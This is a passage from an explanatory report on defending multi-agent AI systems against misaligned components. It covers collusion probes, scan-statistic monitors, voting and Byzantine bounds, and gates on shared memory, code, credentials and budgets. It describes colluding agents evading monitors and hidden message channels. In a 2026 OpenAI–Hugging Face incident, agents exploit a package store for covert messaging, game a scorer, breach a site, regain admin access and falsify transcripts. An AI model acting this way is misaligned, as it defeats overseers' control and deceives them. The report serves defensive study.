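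The researchers tested whether the model uses the direction that the broader probe learned by removing it from the colluders' activations while the colluders wrote. The share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%, whereas removing a random direction had no such effect. Adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the direction represents having an active goal to collude, which an agent may or may not act on.

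### How much the public messages reveal

Comparisons between probes and text monitors can also mislead, because the text sometimes contains no evidence of collusion for a monitor to find. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message supported, then trained a classifier on how each agent's position changed over the rounds. At a 1% false-positive rate, this classifier caught 5% of all attempts and none of those in which the colluders stayed silent about the target. The broader probe caught 86% of all attempts and 77% of the silent ones.

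The 5% is a ceiling only for monitors that track which option each agent supports. The researchers present it as a ceiling for monitors that read the public record, but in the same test, one language model that read the conversation caught 25% of attempts, and a classifier based on word counts caught 20%. Wording and tone must therefore contain evidence beyond the positions that agents take.

The silent attempts were also less dangerous than the others. They made up only 19% of the successful attempts, so about one silent attempt in seven succeeded. It is hard to sway a committee without arguing for something. Colluders in the billing system, however, could do harm without persuading anyone, for instance by leaving out a test, so their silence would be less reassuring.

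For subagents that run on closed models, *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* proposes a collusion detector that needs no access to the models.

### A monitor that runs during the conversation

All these results depend on how a monitor combines the scores of several agents. Mohsin and Rahman tried two scan statistics, which are methods for finding an unusual subset among many units. Statisticians first developed them to find unusual regions on a map. One of the two is the likelihood-ratio search from the worked example, which Rose and colleagues had left untested. The other compares the average score inside a subgroup C with the average outside it:

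S(C) = (mean inside − mean outside) / √(1/|C| + 1/(n − |C|)),

where |C| is the number of agents in the subgroup. The denominator corrects for size, since the average of a few scores varies more by chance than the average of many.

With the four scores from before, the pair of agents 1 and 2 gets (1.95 − (−0.05)) / √(1/2 + 1/2) = 2.0. The most suspicious single agent and the three most suspicious agents together each get 1.3, so the monitor flags the pair. It does not have to try every subgroup, because the best subgroup of any given size consists of the agents with the highest scores. For a system of 20 agents, this takes 19 comparisons instead of about a million.

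Before the vote, this statistic identified all the colluders and no other agents, without being given the number of colluders. Deception Split, which assumes two colluders, worked poorly for larger subgroups. But the scan used scores from the broader probe, so it probably succeeded mostly by finding the agents that had received the instruction.

The running monitor works similarly. After each round of discussion, it raises an alarm if any agent's latest score exceeds a threshold. In the main test, this rule caught 93% of attempts before the discussion ended, with a false-positive rate of 0.8% against a target of 1%. The alarm usually came in the same round the instruction arrived, before the agent had done much with it.

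The researchers record the highest score that each honest run reaches in any round, then set the threshold so that only 1% of these runs exceed it. This method, called conformal calibration, guarantees the chosen false-positive rate for new honest runs, provided they resemble the runs used to set the threshold.

The guarantee failed when the researchers reworded the agents' prompts. Honest agents that had received a private instruction scored higher than expected under wordings absent from the probe's training data, and the false-positive rate rose above its target by an amount the researchers do not report. When they set the threshold on runs with a wording left out of the probe's training, the rate returned to 1.0% for a target of 1%, but it was 5.6% for a target of 5%. Recall with thresholds set this way was 86%. A company that rewrites its subagents' prompts should expect to set the threshold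 again.

Rose and colleagues also describe a monitor that accumulates evidence over a conversation instead of judging each round separately, though they have not yet tested it on a large scale. The monitor starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it after every round by a number that is large when the scores look suspicious. If that number averages at most 1 when nobody colludes, the chance that the value ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the conversation lasts. This could help detect weak signals that persist, but it depends on the same knowledge of how honest agents score, so reworded prompts could break this guarantee too.

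Colluders may also try to evade the monitor. When Mohsin and Rahman told all agents that a monitor was reading their messages and activations, recall for the likelihood-ratio scan fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to avoid detection, recall fell to 55%. Most of the loss came from a general drop in scores, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall. Nobody has yet tested the monitor on agents trained to evade it, rather than only prompted to.

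## Comparing and combining the outputs of several components

The screens described so far try to find misaligned components, and all of them miss some. A company can also limit the damage a misaligned component does without identifying it. If several subagents do the same task separately and a program combines their answers, one bad answer may hardly change the result. This costs several times as much as running one subagent, so the company would probably reserve it for important decisions, such as whether to deploy a release.

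### Votes, medians and trimmed means

Suppose five subagents estimate how many customers a billing error has affected. Four honest ones answer 80, 100, 120 and 140, and a misaligned one answers 10,000. The average is 2,088, which is useless. The median, the middle answer after sorting, is 120. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest, is also 120. Whatever number the misaligned subagent gives, both methods produce a result between 100 and 120.

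If at most f answers are bad, a program can drop the f highest and the f lowest. Any bad answer above all the honest ones is among the f highest, so the program drops it, and the same holds at the bottom. Every remaining answer therefore lies within the range of the honest ones.

A misaligned subagent can still shift the result within that range. If it answers 80 instead of 10,000, it lowers the median to 100, and its answer looks just like an honest one. Its influence therefore grows with the disagreement among the honest subagents. In a yes-or-no vote, it can decide the outcome only if the other four split evenly.

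Voting or taking a median works only if a program can compare the answers. Two correct versions of the same billing function may differ in every line, so the company would have to run them on the same test invoices and compare the results, or let a language model choose between them, which would give that model more influence than any voter.

### Errors with a shared cause

Majority voting works well when voters make their mistakes independently. Suppose five subagents vote on whether a release is ready, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The chance that at least three are wrong is

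10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%.

Now suppose that half of each voter's errors come from one shared cause, such as a false note that all five have read. In 5% of votes the shared cause makes everyone wrong. In the other 95%, each voter errs independently with probability 0.05/0.95 ≈ 5.3%, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. A majority is then wrong in about 0.13% of those cases, and the overall rate is

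0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 5.1%.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority, 5 voters | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| Wrong majority, 11 voters | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| Wrong when all 5 voters agree | 0.002% | 6.5% |

Adding voters hardly helps when errors have a shared cause, and unanimity becomes misleading. A unanimous vote is then wrong 6.5% of the time and a split vote only 0.6%, because the shared cause never produces a split. A company that reviews only split votes would be checking the decisions that are less likely to be wrong.

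Building the voters on models from different developers removes one possible cause of shared errors, but all the voters may still read the same poisoned memory. Voters that collude also err together, but deliberately.

### What the Byzantine bound guarantees

A vote also assumes that everyone sees the same ballots. If subagents send their votes to one another directly, a misaligned one can tell some colleagues "release" and others "hold". In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease described this as the problem of generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. They asked how many members a group needs to reach agreement when f of them are Byzantine and can behave in any way. The answer is

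n ≥ 3f + 1.

A group of three members cannot tolerate one traitor. Suppose the planning subagent tells the coding subagent to release, but the testing subagent claims that the planner told it to hold. Either the planner sent two different messages or the tester is lying. The coding subagent receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which of the two is the traitor. With a fourth member, there are enough reports to decide by majority. The billing system's five subagents could tolerate one traitor, but tolerating two would take seven subagents.

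When the bound holds, a procedure exists that brings all honest members to the same decision, whatever the traitors do. If the honest members all start with the same value, they keep it. The procedure needs at least f + 1 rounds of messages. The shared decision can still be wrong, because honest members who all start with the same mistake will agree on it.

When some members of a group cannot communicate directly, the guarantee also depends on which members are connected. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites the additional condition that f, the number of traitors, must be less than half the graph's connectivity, which is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the group. When all messages pass through one coordinator, removing it splits the group, so the connectivity is 1 and the guarantee does not cover even one traitor. For example, a misaligned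 coordinator could change every message it passes on.

Language-model agents break several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that honest members carry out the procedure exactly, but a language model may misread its instructions or lose track of them. The number of traitors must stay within f, but agents can persuade one another, and a fault in a shared model can turn every member into a traitor. The membership must also be known. Yang and colleagues point out in their survey of multi-agent security that if agents can join or create others during a run, a claim about the tolerable fraction of traitors means little until the system defines who counts as a member.

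### Agreement among language-model agents

Recent experiments suggest that language models are poor at reaching agreement even when all of them are honest. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer any number. In each round they proposed a number, gave a reason, and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if the group stopped within 50 rounds with every honest agent on the same number, one that an honest agent had started with.

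Only 41.6% of the 600 runs with no traitor succeeded. Agents built on Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and those built on the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Mentioning in the prompt that traitors might be present lowered the success rate of Qwen3-14B from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Adding traitors to a group of eight honest agents reduced success further, mostly because the group ran out of time and rarely because it settled on a bad result. Running out of time is the safer failure for a release gate, which can keep holding the release while the subagents disagree. But a misaligned subagent could exploit this to block work indefinitely.

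Anand and Pappas tested whether ordinary code could do better than the agents' own judgement. They ran a similar game with 15 honest agents built on Llama-3.2-3B and a varying number of traitors told to pull the honest agents toward opposite ends of the range. With six traitors among 21 agents, the bound still holds, but the honest agents never agreed in 30 runs. They then added a filter that removed the f highest and f lowest proposals before each agent saw them, and agreement rose to about 100%.

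The filter does not need to be set to the exact number of traitors. When the researchers set it for six and the true number was zero, two or four, the honest agents agreed in all ten runs of each setting. Without the filter, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of runs, respectively. The filter helped even with no traitors, presumably because agents converge more easily on a narrower set of numbers. A company that adopts this method should therefore have a program do the trimming and use the language models only to make proposals.

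This success depended partly on the traitors not knowing about the filter and proposing the extreme values it removes. Anand and Pappas warn that a traitor could evade the filter by proposing values within the range of honest proposals. Their test counted agreement on any number as success, so it does not show that the group would settle on a good one.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports a far more optimistic result. It tested networks of seven agents on school mathematics, with one to six of them malicious. In most of the network shapes, the language-model agents withstood up to six malicious members, far beyond the classical limit of two. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that some possible traitor can defeat a group above the limit. The result probably differs from that of the number game because an agent can check another agent's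 arithmetic but cannot check whether 23 is a better meeting point than 31. Redundancy should therefore work best where each subagent can verify an answer for itself.

Experiments of this kind should also measure whether agreement makes the agents more accurate. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) compares accuracy before and after six rounds of discussion, separately for strong and weak agents. An average over all agents could hide that the weak agents improve while the strong ones adopt the weak agents' mistakes.

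### Weights earned from past answers

If some subagents are more reliable than others, a system can give their votes more weight. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes one existing design that replaces one vote per agent with votes weighted by reputation. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give an explicit rule for learning the weights. Each agent starts at, for example, 0.5, and weights range from 0 to 1. After every task, the system calculates

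new weight = old weight × (1 + η × c × r).

Here, r is a reward from −1 to 1 for the quality of the group's final answer, c is the agent's contribution to that answer, and η sets how fast weights change. One way to calculate c is the Shapley value, which averages how much the reward rises when the agent's answer is added to each possible subset of the other agents' answers. This is impractical when agents talk to each other, because every subset would need its own conversation. In that case, the researchers have a language model read the conversation and judge each agent's contribution.

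An agent can build up weight by behaving well at first. Suppose η × c is 0.1, so each good answer raises an agent's weight by 10% and each bad one lowers it by 10%. Seven good answers raise its weight from 0.5 to 0.97. If it then turns against the group, its weight stays above 0.5 until its seventh bad answer.

Suppose that two misaligned subagents have each earned a weight of 0.97 when the company replaces the other three with new ones. The two old subagents have a combined weight of 1.95, compared with 1.5 for the three honest newcomers. If the newcomers' weights stay at 0.5 and the judge notices every bad answer, the pair wins the next three votes before penalties bring its combined weight below 1.5. If the judge mistakes a bad answer for a good one, the pair gains weight. A cap on each weight would limit the problem, since two agents capped at 0.7 could not outvote three at 0.5.

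Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the rule mainly on groups with three malicious agents and two honest ones. A language model combined the agents' answers with or without the weights. On school mathematics, the weights raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 group from 65% to 75.5%, although simple majority voting did better still. Majority voting can work even when most agents are malicious because these agents sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion. On questions about mathematics and statistics, weighted groups stayed near 31% accuracy with one to four malicious agents, while groups without weights never exceeded 24%.

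The rule failed on programming. A single agent solved 32% of 50 problems. After agents arranged in a chain discussed the problems, each talking only to its neighbours, accuracy was 16% with or without the weights. The researchers blame the judge, GPT-4o mini, which often misjudged the code. When they replaced it with the much weaker Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics, the Qwen2.5 group's accuracy fell by 54%. They acknowledge that if a group needs a very capable judge, it may be better to give that judge the task directly.

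The malicious agents in these tests had hostile prompts from the first question. The results therefore show how quickly weights expose an agent that always misbehaves, but not how well they work against one that waits before misbehaving.

### How team structure limits one bad member

Most teams of agents divide the work, so there may be no second answer to compare. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured how much harm one faulty agent does in teams organised in different ways. They used six existing systems, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or altered its messages directly, by default corrupting a fifth of the lines. The other agents did not know that anything was wrong.

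| Structure | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical: an agent above the others compares their work | 5.5% |
| Flat: all agents talk to one another | 10.5% |
| Linear: each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchies to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same answer. If so, the benefit comes from redundancy and would disappear in a hierarchy where each subagent does a different job. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchies, depending on how errors were introduced. In the tests of concealed agents described earlier, a layered team lost more accuracy on school mathematics than a team of peers.

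The task mattered as much as the structure. Performance fell by 22.6% on programming and 9.9% on mathematics, but by only about 5% on translation and judging texts. One wrong line can break a program, while a translation with one poor word is still mostly right. Errors in agents that assign work also did more harm than errors in agents that carry it out. In one five-agent system, the programming score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer.

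In a three-agent system with an analyst, a programmer and a tester, the faulty instructions lowered the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. Huang and colleagues tried two repairs. Telling every agent to challenge the work it receives raised the score to 70.7, and adding an inspector that checks and corrects every message raised it to 74.4. Using both raised it to 75.0. These repairs rely on agents noticing the error, which a misleading comment can prevent. In one example, an agent left a bug in the code but added a comment saying that it had corrected the bug, and another agent accepted the code. The inspector also needs protection, since it can rewrite any message between the other agents.

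### How the method of combination matters

The *Among Us* experiments, in which one malicious model joined five ordinary ones, also show how the method of combining outputs affects the damage. Yang and colleagues tested eight methods. Only the two malicious models made by training, one fine-tuned on bad answers and one trained with reversed rewards, were compatible with all eight. The table gives average scores over the ten test sets, calculated from the published results, with the more damaging of those two models:

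| How the system combines its members | No malicious member | One malicious member |
|---|---|---|
| A language model picks one member per question | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| A graph neural network picks one member per question | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Members debate | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Members give each other feedback | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| The system averages their next-token scores | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| The system amplifies the best member's differences from the worst | 0.44 | 0.41 |
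| The system merges weights, keeping only members that help | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| The system merges weights from all members | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The two methods that pick a single member lost the most, because a malicious model that gets picked writes the whole answer. Averaging next-token scores gives each of the six models a sixth of the influence on every word, and the malicious one made no difference on average. But averaging worked badly even without a malicious model, scoring 0.19 on a set of data-science programming problems where the first method in the table scored 0.85. Averaging and merging also need access to the models' internals, which rules out closed models.

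Merging only the models that help is an admission test, because the system adds a model only if it improves the score on test data. The test kept out these malicious models, which gave bad answers all the time, but a model that misbehaves only when triggered could pass.

Adding more malicious models to the pool did far more damage. With five, performance fell by 88.0% on a test of whether models decline requests they should not fulfil, and by 58.9% on school mathematics. Malicious models that all misbehaved in the same way also did more harm than a varied set, as expected when errors are shared.

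Yang and colleagues then tried removing suspicious members before combining the answers, either by having the members vote on which to exclude or by having an outside model score their first answers and exclude the lowest. On average, these methods restored 95.3% of the original performance, with the outside model doing somewhat better than the vote. On the test of declining requests, the average was only 89.2%, and the worst case was about 75%. The 95.3% average may also overstate how well the defence works. In one case, the programming score rose from 0.64 in the clean pool to 0.88 with the outside model, so part of the gain came from removing weak answers of any kind.

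### Consistency between answers to different questions

When subagents answer different questions, a program can still check whether their answers fit together. Suppose the planning subagent gives a probability of 0.6 that a release will be ready on Friday, and the testing subagent gives a probability of 0.6 that it won't be. Each number is reasonable alone, but the two should add up to 1. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026, presented in ICML workshops) measures such a conflict by the compositional residual, which is the distance from the stated numbers to the nearest consistent ones.

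For an event and its negation, the consistent pairs (p, q) form the line p + q = 1. The residual is the distance to that line,

|p + q − 1| / √2.

For the pair (0.6, 0.6), the nearest consistent pair is (0.5, 0.5), so the residual is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14. The residual can also be calculated for larger sets of answers. In one of Kotawala's examples, four components each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the year's largest stock-market launch by an American AI start-up. Exactly one sector could win, but the four probabilities added up to 2.50, giving a residual of 0.749.

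Checking each component separately cannot ensure that their combined answers are consistent. Kotawala proves that components whose own answers are consistent are guaranteed to give consistent combined answers only when no rule connects one component's questions to another's. He then tested 1,876 sets of related forecasting questions, assigning each question at random to one of four language models. The combined answers were inconsistent in 33% of sets that linked two events by "and", 43% of those that used "or", 66% of those with an event and its negation, and 94% of those with several outcomes of which exactly one could occur. With more capable models, 97.8% of sets of this last type were inconsistent, although the average residual in those sets fell from 0.118 to 0.072.

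Honest components therefore disagree much of the time, and a gate that held every inconsistent result would have stopped about 54% of the 1,876 sets. Kotawala suggests a threshold of about 0.15, which caught 91% of the most harmful cases with a false-positive rate of 3.1%. "Harmful" means that someone betting on the inconsistent numbers would have done much worse than with consistent ones. However, the paper reports an AUROC of only 0.775 for predicting losses in actual payoffs, and a screen with 91% recall at 3.1% false positives must have an AUROC of at least 0.88. The threshold thus appears to come from the paper's other measure of harm, forecast error, which is easier to predict because it is mathematically tied to the residual.

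A program can also repair the numbers by replacing them with the nearest consistent ones. This takes about a millisecond and works well for honest mistakes, but it is risky if one component may be misaligned. Suppose an honest testing subagent gives a probability of 0.9 that the release is not ready, and a misaligned one gives a probability of 0.9 that it is. The repair changes both numbers to 0.5, so the misaligned subagent has pulled the honest estimate down from 0.9. The residual is 0.57, which is large enough to justify holding the result until somebody finds out which subagent is wrong.

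The method needs a list of the rules that connect the answers. Kotawala assumes the system's designers provide this list and has no method yet for extracting the rules from free-form conversation. Consistent numbers can also be false, because a misaligned subagent that knows another component's estimate can report the exact value that makes the residual zero.

Similar checks are possible without probabilities. In the earlier example of the deleted test, the planning subagent could have listed the 40 required tests beforehand. A simple program could then have compared the list with the 39 results and held the report, without judging why one was missing.

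## Controlling writes to shared memory, code, tools and budgets

A program that holds back the testing subagent's report achieves little if the subagent can write to the repository and mark the release as tested. With any screen, even a correct verdict is useless if the output can reach the shared resource by another route, so the company has to control the routes as well as judge the outputs.

### One checkpoint for every write

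In computer security, this remedy is called complete mediation. Every write to a shared resource, and every use of a privilege such as a password or a budget, must pass a checkpoint that can refuse it. In the billing system, the company would move the write passwords for the repository and the memory from all five subagents to a separate program, the gate. To change either one, a subagent would send a request to the gate, which would make the change if it approved.

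Security engineers call such a gate a reference monitor if no request can bypass it, the programs it controls cannot alter it, and it is simple enough for people to verify. The gate should therefore run under its own account and keep its rules and logs where no subagent can write to them. A language model makes a poor gate by this standard because the text it reads can influence it. The company can still use a model's score, but an ordinary program should make the final decision.

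*Maris* (2025) applies this idea to messages and tool calls by adding a reference monitor to AG2, a framework for building multi-agent systems. Before AG2 delivers a message, the monitor translates the sender, recipient and content into a statement in temporal logic, which can express rules about the order and timing of events. A rule for the billing system might forbid the searching subagent from contacting outside websites once it has received a customer record. A policy enforcer checks the statement against the rules, and a tool call runs only if it breaks none of them. The monitor also checks each tool's result against a declared format before the agents share it.

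Yang and colleagues point out in their survey of multi-agent security that *Maris* assumes the relevant messages and tool calls pass through its monitors. If two subagents exchange information through a file that no rule covers, the monitor may not check the exchange. The rules also depend on the declared formats, so a rule about customer numbers cannot catch a number hidden in free text.

*An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) defines a similar gateway as a function that blocks a message when it returns 0. A gate for shared resources needs a third output, "hold", because many writes are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful.

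### A write to shared memory, step by step

Early multi-agent systems gave each agent its own memory. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), later systems moved to shared stores to reduce duplicated work, but simple versions became cluttered, had conflicts between simultaneous writes and lacked access rules.

Suppose the searching subagent reads a public forum and wants to save the note "Refunds under €10 need no approval". The company's actual rule is that every refund needs approval. With a gate, the write would go like this:

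1. **Proposal.** The subagent sends the note to the gate. The other subagents cannot see it yet.
2. **Label.** The gate records the note's provenance: the subagent, the task, the time, the forum page, and every memory entry that the subagent read during the task. The gate takes this from its own logs, since a subagent could leave out a source.
3. **Check.** The gate applies fixed rules, such as "notes about payments need a source inside the company", along with the content checks described earlier.
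4. **Quarantine.** If the note fails a check, the gate moves it to a separate store that only a reviewer can read.
5. **Commit.** If the note passes, the gate adds it to shared memory with its label and keeps any older version.
6. **Revocation.** If somebody later finds that the note is false, the gate stops serving it and uses the labels to find whatever came from it.

In this case the gate quarantines the note because it came from a public forum. If the subagent had instead misread one of the company's own documents, the note might well have passed. Some false notes will reach the memory this way, so the gate has to keep good enough records for them to be removed later.

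Quarantine also delays honest work. The searching subagent could keep working with the held note in a private copy of the memory, as long as the gate also holds everything the subagent writes based on that note. This is called a staged write. If the reviewer rejects the note, the company can discard the private copy without repairing anything shared.

Existing systems cover parts of this sequence. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites SSGM, a proposal for gates that validate writes and filter reads, and Collaborative Memory, which controls access through a graph of provenance labels. It also observes that in most memory products the application owns the memory, and it moves access and filtering into a layer beneath all the agents. This design is meant for personalisation, but it would also suit a gate, since agents could reach the memory only through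 that layer.

### Notes that contradict each other

The refund note may conflict with a correct note already in memory. A memory system can keep the newer note, keep the one with the better source, or show both.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies four failures of shared memory: leaks to agents without permission, the spread of outdated information, lasting contradictions, and the loss of provenance. Its memory service, MemClaw, limits who may read an entry, tracks which version is current, records where entries came from, and controls how they move between agents. The paper also introduces a test tool that runs one experiment for each of these functions on the live service. These tests can show whether MemClaw enforces its rules, but it would still accept a false entry that follows them.

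Letting the newer version replace the older one works for facts that change, such as a customer's address. It is risky when a component may be misaligned, because the component can overwrite any conflicting entry by writing last.

Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, found that agents did better when they could see conflicting memory entries. They tested five mechanisms from the agent-memory literature by removing each one separately, with a fixed budget and a success threshold they had declared beforehand. The only mechanism that passed gives the debating agents a ranked list of the conflicting entries instead of a single winner. (This is a different group from the one behind *The Adaptive Interrogator*.)

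Showing the conflict raised the F1 score by 0.34 and cut successful attacks from 22 to 7 of 122 poisoned items (18% to 6%) with the same resources. The reported p-value of 0.0003 fits a result in which 16 attacks stopped working and one started to. The effect also appeared with two different retrieval methods. However, these agents were debating a question, so they had a reason to examine conflicting evidence. A coding subagent under time pressure might just use the top entry. The method also cannot help if the memory holds only the false note.

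Other designs try to calibrate or repair the memory itself. *EquiMem* (Meng, Narvekar and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the shared memory of debating agents using a game-theoretic equilibrium, a state in which no participant can do better by changing only its own choice. This kind of method presumably depends on how well the game describes the agents' goals, and a misaligned agent may have different ones. Yang and colleagues also list "self-healing" memory among the defences in their survey. Such memory needs something sound to repair from, such as an earlier copy or an outside source, so a component that can alter the copy can also control the repair.

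### Code merges

A code repository already provides some of what the gate needs, because version control keeps every earlier version and records who submitted each change. The coding subagent can work freely on its own branch, a separate copy of the code, so the gate only has to control merges into the main version.

The gate should run the tests from a copy that the coding and testing subagents cannot edit. Otherwise, the subagent in the earlier example could delete the failing test before the gate ran it. As with a newly admitted component, the gate should also fingerprint the files it tested and merge only files that match those fingerprints.

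Version control does not normally record why a subagent made a change. The company would have to record, with each change, the memory entries and messages the subagent had read. Without them, someone who later finds a false entry or message could not tell which code depends on it.

### Credentials that carry a purpose

If the coordinator gives a subagent the coordinator's password, the subagent can do everything the coordinator can. A delegation token gives narrower access. It is a signed digital record of who may do what, for which task and until when. The gate checks the token each time a subagent uses it.

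Suppose the coordinator may read and correct all invoices until 6 p.m. It gives the planning subagent a token to read the March invoices until 3 p.m., and the planner gives another subagent a token to read ten of those invoices until 2 p.m. At every step, the new permissions must be a subset of the old ones, and the new token must not expire later than the old one. Even if the last subagent is misaligned, its token lets it read only those ten invoices.

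A program can easily check whether an invoice is one of the ten, but checking why a subagent wants to read it is much harder. A subagent with permission to read invoices "to correct rounding errors" could read the same ten invoices to collect customers' addresses, and the request would look identical. In their survey, Yang and colleagues describe two proposals that address this problem. Agentic JWT ties each authorisation to the user's intent and the current workflow, and SentinelAgent checks intent along a chain of delegations. But Yang and colleagues consider it an open problem to preserve intent, scope and provenance when agents rephrase a task as they pass it on.

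The key that signs tokens also has to stay secret, since anyone who obtains it can issue new ones. If the company cancels a token, it has to cancel every token derived from it too. A subagent still keeps any data it copied before its token was cancelled.

### Compute budgets

A budget needs a gate because subagents that check the balance separately can exceed it even when all of them are honest. Suppose 100 units of computing time remain and three subagents check the balance at once. Each sees 100 and starts a job that needs 80, so together they use 240. A gate prevents this by reserving units before a job starts. It grants the first request, leaving 20 units, and refuses the other two.

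A subagent that can create new agents can get around a per-agent limit. If it has 100 units and starts ten helpers with 100 units each, it effectively has 1,100. The helpers' units should therefore come out of the subagent's own allowance. A separate cap for each subagent also limits delaying agents like the one described earlier, which used up tokens without submitting wrong answers.

The reviewer's time is also a budget that a misaligned subagent can use up. If a reviewer can examine 40 quarantined items a day and the subagent submits 400 borderline notes, work from honest subagents may wait ten days, or the reviewer may start approving items without reading them. Limiting how many items each subagent can have in quarantine would reduce this risk.

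### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

A gate's main weakness is a route around it that nobody knew about. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran the agents in isolated environments, with some safeguards switched off, and intended each agent to work alone. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared package store, and many used it to post messages to each other.

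Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and agents reached its production systems and private data.

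Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents instead looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and the attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

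The board also let a few agents direct many others. METR estimates that one agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that agent.

METR found that agents could post on the board with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. They did this by creating directories in the store's cache, where other agents could read the directory names. A permission that seemed to allow only reading therefore also allowed writing. To find such routes, an operator has to test what a component can change with each permission, including through side effects such as cached files and logs.

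OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem, as its own account shows:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the store for messages in June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
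| 5 July | After the store failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the store offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving the store's access roles | On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and began containing them |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know on 5 and 6 July that the board existed or why the communication mattered. The rebuild closed the route to administrator access that OpenAI had found, but agents set up a new board on 8 July. This time they put their messages in directory names instead of in files, so a check on file contents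 would have missed them.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Yet there was a great deal of evidence, including the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning that OpenAI later gave METR. OpenAI says that the monitor it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made this judgement after learning what to look for. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

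The counts are also approximate. METR notes that its data missed a small part of the communication and that it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, the gate's own log of what it executed is the safer source for provenance, since an agent may be able to influence its transcript.

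Stored items can also have misleading names. OpenAI reports that agents put their own content in the store under a trusted item's name, although it found no evidence that anything ran that content. A gate that compares fingerprints instead of names would detect the mismatch.

After the incident, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of written reasoning. These measures address the routes OpenAI knows about. It also plans to use its own models to search regularly for new routes, which seems necessary given how quickly the second board appeared.

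### Why stopping the source is not enough

Many of the agents in the attack stopped running on 12 July, which contained them but did not repair the system. According to OpenAI, agents from a different model found key material on 19 July that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used it to regain administrator access.

The first message board may also have affected a model's weights in ways that rebuilding the store could not undo. The agents that set up the second board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which likely made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents.

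In the first hours of 20 July alone, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used this family of models, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale in the billing system. Suppose the false refund note came from a misread company document and passed the gate. The planning subagent includes it in a summary of the billing rules. The coordinator then shortens this summary into a briefing for new subagents. The coding subagent reads only the briefing and removes the approval step for refunds under €10. The system pays out 340 refunds before an accountant notices. The company now has to find and repair all of the following:

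| What to find | Where to look | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The false note | The accountant's report | Revoke it, but keep a copy and its label |
| The planner's summary | Labels that list the note as a source | Rewrite it from its other sources |
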